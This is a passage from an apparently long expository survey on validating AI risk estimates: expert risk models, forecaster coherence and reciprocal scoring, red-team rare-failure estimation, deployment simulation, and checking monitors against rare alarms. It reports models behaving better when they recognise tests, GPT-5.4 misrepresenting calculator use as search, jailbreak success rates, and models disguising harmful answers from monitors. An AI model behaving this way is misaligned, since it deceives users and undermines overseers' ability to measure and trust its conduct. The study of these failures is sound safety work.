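Researchers have nevertheless begun to build similar models for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a score on a test of dangerous capabilities is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace one. Such a score doesn't measure how many people would misuse the capability or how much harm they would do.

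Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to fill this gap. For each type of attack, they multiply four quantities:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. Past incidents and expert review supply values for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

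The benchmark score and some of the figures from past incidents are measured, but the link between them is a judgment. Nobody has measured how much more often a criminal gang using an AI model breaks into a company when the model can solve a harder puzzle.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine security experts worked on one of these, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The risk model had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make, each with a range, and revised them after a discussion. To cover all nine types, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

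Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times Claude's. Even close agreement would not have shown that either Claude or the experts were calibrated.

Some of the estimates were also inconsistent. One human expert gave a value one-third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Claude sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though such a model could, by definition, also solve the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, the computed risk fell when attackers gained access to AI, partly because Claude had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower ones. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

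The method also does not fully meet the two conditions for a calibrated product. The experts estimated the probability of each step by explicitly assuming only that the previous step had succeeded, not all the earlier ones. In the example of the strong and weak candidates, this shortcut gives 19% instead of 27%. The real error may be smaller, because the experts also knew the type of attacker and the AI's benchmark score, which account for some of the dependence between steps. The methodology paper sets the probability of unlisted paths to zero for simplicity, and says the method will probably underestimate total risk when damage is fat-tailed.

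In a very small early check, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can spot wrong numbers, but not that the other nine were right.

Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on many basic choices, such as which structure suits which risk and how many scenarios are enough. Workshop participants thought that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover a fraction of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Participants also doubted that more detailed models would be better, since added steps need data that nobody has. Using language models as experts is also difficult because they are built much like the systems whose risk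 they are estimating.

### A bioterrorism estimate and its weakest steps

A simpler model, published by the research organization GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti (2025) estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. The estimate assumes that nobody takes new precautions.

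The table gives Righetti's values for biology PhDs with laboratory experience, for science and engineering graduates, and for other people, in that order.

| Quantity | Without this AI help | With it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Education statistics |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Randomized trials |
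| Share whom someone would catch or stop | 67%; 33%; 33% | Same | Mostly judgment |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Judgment, from very few past cases |
| Share of attacks that start an epidemic | 20% | Same | Judgment |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | Judgment, guided by past epidemics |

The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their similar answers are only weak independent support, because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis.

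Active Site's laboratory trial, in which language models gave novices no significant help, tested something close to the second row. A rough 95% interval for the difference between its two arms excludes a benefit of more than about seven percentage points, so the models in that trial probably fell short of a ten-point threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants produced a harmless virus and were not a sample of science graduates. The best argument for breaking a risk into steps is that the trial still provided evidence about one step of a catastrophe that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues recommend more such partial tests.

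No similar trial could measure how many people would try. If a fifth of attacks start an epidemic, Righetti's totals imply roughly one attack every 130 years without the AI help and one every 19 years with it. If AI passed both thresholds, ten years without an attack would then be only about 1.6 times as likely if AI had made no difference as if Righetti's estimate were right.

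## Can coherence or agreement between forecasters replace outcomes?

The laboratory trial tested one step on the way to an epidemic, but someone still had to run it and count the results. Coherence checks and agreement scores don't require results, so an assessor can use them as soon as the forecasts are made, even when the event is human extinction.

### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Most coherence checks come from three rules:

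- Nested events: if one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more probable of the two. Extinction by 2050 can't be likelier than extinction by 2100.
- Exclusive events: if two events can't both happen, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- Complementary events: the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that humanity goes extinct from any cause by then. The first event is a case of the second, so at least one figure is wrong. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total Brier penalty, whatever happens. Giving both events a 2.5% chance is one such alternative here.

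| Outcome | Penalty for 3% and 2% | Penalty for 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |
| Extinction by AI | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |

The check can't show which figure to change. The 3% could be right and the 2% too low, or both could be far too high.

Forecasts can also be coherent at any level of risk. The public's median answers about extinction and extinction by AI pass the nested test whether given as percentages or as odds, although the answers given as odds were at least 600,000 times lower than those given as percentages.

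Assessors should apply these checks to individuals, because a group's medians can fail them even if every member is coherent. Suppose three people consider only two causes of extinction, AI and pandemics, which they treat as mutually exclusive. The first gives AI 1% and pandemics 0%, the second gives AI 0% and pandemics 1%, and the third gives each 1%. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%, but the median of the three people's totals is only 1%.

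### Do coherent people forecast better?

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* reports that removing the incoherence from each judge's forecasts made them more accurate. De Finetti's theorem predicts this improvement in the Brier score, so the improvement is weak evidence that coherent people understand the world better. The gain can also be tiny for rare events. In the example above, it is 0.00005 if nobody goes extinct.

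A more direct approach is to test people and then see how well they forecast. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people tests of numeracy, visual puzzles, belief updating and the coherence of their forecasts, among other skills. The participants also forecast 15 quantities. Overall test performance had a correlation of −0.71 with forecasting scores, for which lower is better. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 quantities, the correlation was about −0.67.

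Much shorter tests worked nearly as well. In the first study, average scores on the full set, which took about 103 minutes, had a correlation of −0.70 with forecasting scores. For a selection that took 17 minutes, the correlation was −0.61. One of the most informative tests takes two or three minutes and measures denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer, say, 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10.

These correlations are strong, but they are for the tests as a whole, so they don't show how much coherence contributes. The tests also distinguished among weak forecasters better than among strong ones. If skill varied half as much among superforecasters and experts as it did in the second study, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41. And the participants forecast ordinary quantities, not rare events.

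### Consistency checks for language models

Language models are easier to check for coherence than people are. An assessor can ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes four checks for models that forecast:

- Negation: the probabilities that over half of US senators will be women in 2035, and that half or fewer will be, must add up to one.
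- Paraphrasing: two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.
- Monotonicity: a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next.
- Bayes' rule: for any two events, P(A|B) × P(B) must equal P(B|A) × P(A).

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a rule for nested events. It also suggests checking whether a model's probabilities match its answer about which of two events is more likely.

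Small probabilities need a stricter version of the negation check. If a model gives extinction a 0.1% chance and survival a 99% chance, the second answer implies a 1% risk of extinction, ten times the first. The two answers add up to 99.1%, so an assessor who allowed errors of up to one percentage point would miss the discrepancy. Comparing the two implied risks as a ratio makes more sense.

A forecaster with no knowledge can also easily pass the negation, paraphrasing and nested-event checks by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question, even though this gives human extinction a 50% chance.

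### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Coherence checks give a forecaster no reason to work hard on a question that will never resolve. Reciprocal scoring, a method from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tries to supply one:

1. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster studies the question, discusses it within the group and submits a forecast.
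3. The organizer pays each forecaster according to how close that forecast is to the other group's median.

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. The forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Any of the three figures could then be a stable outcome, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

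Now suppose that Anna always does the careful work, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that the prize is worth the effort. If they also believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable outcome, whether or not it is correct.

A second model allows for forecasters who also care about the truth. Let α be how much a forecaster cares about being right and π how much the prize matters. The forecaster's best answer is

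(α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π).

If all forecasters have unbiased evidence of the same quality, each one's own evidence is the best guide to both quantities. They then do best by reporting honestly, and a larger prize makes it worthwhile to gather better evidence.

### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One competed for prizes for matching the outcomes, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a prize lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

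The table shows median errors on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

| Group | Error of central estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both accuracy prizes helped, and they worked about equally well for central estimates. For full ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

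This is good evidence that predicting skilled forecasters' answers can motivate as much effort as predicting outcomes. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters who forecast this kind of question well, so matching the panel brought them closer to the truth. Nobody knows whether matching a panel would also bring forecasters closer to the truth on questions about extinction.

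The second experiment was closer to the method's intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or school closures, would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the US. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Some later research supports parts of the ranking, such as the low position of contact tracing. But the forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders as the most effective single policy, and several studies found weaker evidence for them.

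The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which can be checked against reported deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the US reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed about the policies but still badly underestimated deaths in both years.

### When everyone shares the same error

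If all the forecasters make the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it. Worse, it discourages anyone who notices the mistake from correcting it. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a risk is 3% but expects the others to say 0.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to this person as the truth, the formula gives a best answer of

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.75%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a commentary on the method, similarly argues that if people expect poor forecasters to take part, everyone will converge on a poor answer. It also notes that forecasters could match the best research on COVID-19 policies just by finding the same paper and reporting its results.

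Karger and colleagues reply that organizers should choose forecasters whose records give them reason to trust each other's judgment. They also recommend large teams, so that important evidence is unlikely to reach only one team. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In an anonymous survey after the policy experiment, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by a small amount on average.

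These precautions work better against laziness and missing information than against shared error. If 50 people dismiss an article for the same reason, the group doesn't get 50 independent chances to learn from it. A good record on short-range questions can also lead forecasters to trust each other about extinction even when they are wrong.

In their 2022 proposal for forecasting existential risk, Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict checkable outcomes. They therefore propose scoring the same short-range questions both reciprocally and against outcomes, which would show how quickly the link between the two scores weakens as the time horizon lengthens. This test is sensible, but it would leave a large gap between the longest-range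 questions that resolve and questions about extinction.

### People who predicted others well

The extinction tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

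| Group | Extinction, all members | Extinction, best fifth at predicting others | Catastrophe, all members | Catastrophe, best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

Among these skilled predictors, the gap between the groups' extinction estimates shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold. But the top fifth included only five experts, and their low estimates may have little to do with better judgment of the risk.

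Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Experts who think like superforecasters would also find their forecasts easier to predict, which could explain why the highest-scoring experts gave low estimates.

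Karger and colleagues report that the tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. They misjudged other people, but not necessarily AI. If people tend to assume that others share their views, anyone with an unusual opinion will score poorly at predicting others' views, even if the opinion is correct.

The low estimates would deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts were also good at predicting events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute says there is evidence linking this skill to short-range accuracy, but not enough evidence about long-range accuracy. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

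### Two hundred and forty-one models

Language models are an extreme example of forecasters that agree without being independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On 6 November 2026, Kauk queried each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access.

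| | Language models, default settings | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

We can't treat the models as independent judges, because they learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Treating the models as independent would give their mean a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points and imply that the risk is almost certainly between 9.6% and 10.8%. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their effective sample size would be about two. Even that correction assumes that the errors average out to zero, but a number that every model learned from the same sources could be wrong by any amount.

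Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and suggests that they reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models to behave. Estimates from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5, but were no higher or lower. The newer models may contain more information about AI, or they may share more training data.

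Copying doesn't seem to explain everything about the answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. The higher estimates may rest on better reasons for concern, or they may result from training on more of the arguments for it. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data. If they did, copying those figures could not explain the agreement, although the models could still share mistakes from the rest of their training data.

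## How can red-teamers' estimates of rare model failures be checked?

Anyone with access to an AI model can run it thousands of times and count its failures, whereas nobody can rerun history to count extinctions. But a red team may make only thousands of attempts before a model's release, while users send popular models billions of queries a day. Testing would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100 million queries, but users would encounter it about ten times in every billion.

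### What a clean result implies

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and none works. If the attempts were independent random draws from the queries that users will send, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate in use. But red-teamers choose their attempts, and many resemble each other. If the 10,000 are variations on 20 ideas, and variations on the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is close to 20 and the limit rises to about 15%.

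The choice of queries can bias the result in either direction. Red-teamers concentrate on queries they expect to be dangerous, so ordinary use may be much safer than the limit suggests. Finding no failures is weaker evidence about attackers with more time, or about uses that nobody on the team thought of. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so a search can't justify confidence that a system will never behave catastrophically.

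A query that fails to draw out a harmful answer once may still succeed the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

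Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of the examples from traditional evaluations.

### Failure types that nobody has seen

Red teams usually find some failures, and what they find is evidence about what they have missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a way to use such evidence during their wartime codebreaking. If 1,000 attempts reveal 12 types of failure that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next attempt shows a new type is about

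12/1,000 = 1.2%.

This is because an attempt shows a type of failure missing from the other 999 only if that type appeared exactly once, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 attempts. The next attempt will be compared with 1,000 others instead of 999, so its chance of showing a new type is about the same, 12 in 1,000. Failure types that appeared more than once don't affect the estimate.

With so few observations, the Good–Turing estimate is rough. If five other types appeared twice each, its standard error would be about half a percentage point. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types, since narrower types are more likely to appear only once.

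The method assumes that all the attempts, including the next one, are independent draws from the same distribution. Red-teamers rarely work that way. If they find a weakness and try it 10 more times, a type seen once becomes one seen 11 times, and the estimate falls even though they have learned nothing about other weaknesses. If engineers repair the model after each discovery, later attempts test a different model. A random sample of real conversations comes much closer to meeting the assumption.

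Even then, 1.2% is the chance that *one* more attempt reveals a new type of failure, and that failure could be trivial or disastrous. An extension of the method predicts how many new types a second batch will reveal. Its simple form becomes unreliable when the second batch is larger than the first, and a model's users may send millions of times as many queries as its testers did.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

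Researchers can forecast failures much further ahead if they measure each query's elicitation probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* as the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably look safe in a test, but that probability still provides information about worse queries that the test didn't include.

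The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. In this hypothetical example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
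| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so the next three exponents are −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19.

The method gives each query a score, s = −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. If S(s) is the share of queries that score above s, extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores will lie near a straight line:

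ln S(s) = as + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n should then score above −(ln n + b)/a, and they convert that score back to a probability.

They tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, then compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast how often different job descriptions and personalities would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

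| Forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for dangerous information | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability (from 1,000 test queries) | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of job descriptions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

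These averages come from errors measured on a logarithmic scale. In the first row, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's. Understating the risk is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

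This is one of the few times researchers have checked forecasts of rare events against many outcomes. But most of the outcomes were computed probabilities of one particular harmful sentence, which are quicker to measure than whether a whole answer is harmful. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

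### When the test lacks a dangerous kind of query

The test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same source, and real users' queries may differ from them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest such probability was too low for all 11 models they tested.

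One possible reason is that a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 300 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. A test of 50 queries has an 85% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, even if it fits them well.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained a small model so that its highest scores would follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible. They warn that this training might lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in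 training.

### Sampling from an altered model

The forecasts above need an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating a very small one by counting takes an enormous number of answers. Importance sampling reduces the number. Researchers sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reduce the weight of each failure according to how much likelier the alteration made it. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, and q(x) is the altered model's, then

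failure rate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × failure(x),

where failure(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and the average is over outputs from the altered model. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses the same identity to study rare inputs.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original's failure rate is then about 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the original would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure.

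Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against direct counts from 10,000 answers per query. The estimates were similar to the counts and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Direct counts are a weak standard for the rarest failures, because one failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

Angell and colleagues also found that an estimate for one wording of a request may be useless for another. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million, but it was 1 in 700 for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. They therefore used 30% of a large set of rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. However, they split the set at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts, and the result doesn't show that the method works for new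 kinds of request.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model doesn't make the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a model makes one kind of coding error in 1 of every 100,000 answers and another kind in 1 of every million, and the alteration makes only the second kind common. A sample of 1,000 of the altered model's answers will probably contain no errors of the first kind, so the estimate of the original model's total error rate will be about 1 in a million, 11 times too low.

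Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem in practice. In one test of insecure code, reweighting gave an estimate only 1.3% as large as the directly counted rate. Their main method estimates how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extends that trend back to the original model. It came within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of 41 cases, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. In the test where reweighting failed, the trend estimate was only 31% too high. But when the altered model reproduced the original's failures, reweighting was usually more accurate, and the trend estimate was once five times too high. An assessor can't tell in advance which situation applies, although a large difference between the two estimates is a warning. The evidence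 comes from one model with eight billion parameters and short coding tasks.

Direct counts are impractical for still rarer events, because estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% would take about 100 billion outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead chose events whose probabilities they could calculate without counting, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step. Adding up the target word's probabilities in each text until the word first appears, then averaging the totals over many texts, estimates the probability that the word will appear, even if none of them contains it.

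The events had probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate from the altered model, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. Researchers can therefore measure one-in-a-billion probabilities in language models, though so far only in small models and for events that stand in for real failures.

### Forecasts from OpenAI's safety staff

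Developers can also forecast failure rates before a release and compare the forecasts with the rates seen afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. Another model then checked the new responses for misbehaviour, and the staff used the resulting rates as forecasts. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although they had updated the procedure after GPT-5.4's release.

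OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across several releases, including some that the staff forecast in hindsight. But a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the simpler forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall.

The simulation did better than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. Selecting cases by outcome favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of them, just as a cautious forecaster looks bad when people examine only disasters.

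The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. They calculate that the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had been perfect.

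People outside OpenAI can make similar forecasts from public conversations. The company found that 95% of the rates measured on one public collection were within a factor of 11 of the rates in real use. But the simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for those.

### Testing red-teamers' own probabilities

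OpenAI's forecasts came from a procedure, so they aren't evidence that red-teamers' personal probabilities are calibrated. To test those probabilities, an assessor would need to ask questions that can be settled. Nobody can prove that a model's safeguards are impossible to bypass, so the assessor could ask whether a second team will find a way past them within 500 hours. The assessor could pool many such questions about different models and safeguards and apply the expected-count test.

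Rare-event sampling could provide seed questions with much smaller probabilities. An assessor could measure a model's failure rate on a defined set of queries, keep it secret, and ask red-teamers to estimate it after a day with the model. A red-teamer who says 1 in a million when the measured rate is 1 in 10,000 has clearly underestimated it.

### From a failure rate to a catastrophe

Each of these estimates depends on a person or program to recognize when a defined behaviour has occurred. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a measured failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might consist entirely of false alarms. A judge can also miss harmful answers, particularly if a capable model has learned to disguise them.

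The failure rate also depends on what people ask. In OpenAI's study, changes in users' conversations caused only modest errors in the estimates, but the new model was replacing a similar one in the same product. Past conversations would be a poorer guide if the company gave the model control of a laboratory or a bank account.

Deliberate misuse can change a model's failure rate overnight. Suppose one query in a billion gets past the model's safeguards. If someone publishes a query that works, 10,000 people may send it the next day. The old failure rate would then no longer apply, even though the model hadn't changed. Jones and colleagues assumed in their tests that attackers don't learn from their failures, although real attackers do.

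Even a perfect forecast of harmful answers wouldn't be enough to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, because that also depends on who receives the answers and whether anyone stops those people. The risk models for cyberattacks and bioterrorism had to rely largely on judgment for both factors.

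## How can a monitor be checked when real alarms are rare?

Almost all the actions a monitor judges are harmless, so most of its alarms can be false even if it is excellent.

Suppose 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million actions, 100 will be harmful, and the monitor will catch 99 of them. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless actions, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, will be real.

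Such a monitor is still useful, because a flagged action is nearly 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But it would have to flag only 1 harmless action in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. An assessor would need about 300,000 harmless test cases without a false alarm to show that its false alarm rate is that low, by the rule of three.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

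Developers often test monitors on sets in which half the actions are harmful, because a realistic set would contain almost no harmful ones. A monitor can be perfectly calibrated on such a set and still be wildly wrong in use. The correction uses odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the test set).

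A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the test set and 1 to 99,999 in use, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009%.

| Probability on a half-harmful test set | If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the monitor's discrimination stays the same. It assumes that harmful actions get the same distribution of scores in use as in the test, and that harmless actions do too. It also requires the base rate, which the assessor may know only to within a factor of ten or worse. Small corrected probabilities will be off by the same factor as the base rate.

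The corrected probabilities are easiest to check when they are high. If the monitor gives each of 200 actions a 50% chance of being harmful, a reviewer can read all 200 and count the harmful ones. Among actions given a 0.009% chance, only about 1 in 11,000 should be harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 55,000 to find five.

### Auditing the actions that raised no alarm

Misses are harder to count than false alarms for the same reason. In a million actions, the monitor in the example raises about 1,000 alarms, and a small team can review them all. Any harmful actions it missed are among the other 999,000.

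If auditors check 3,000 unflagged actions out of a million at random and find nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions could still be harmful by the rule of three. That is about 1,000 missed cases, when we would expect only ten harmful actions in the whole million. If the monitor missed ten, the auditors would have to read about 260,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

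Auditors can do better by checking more of the actions that came close to raising an alarm. They then have to weight what they find, as in this hypothetical audit:

| Monitor's score | Unflagged actions | Audited | Harmful actions found | Weight of each | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
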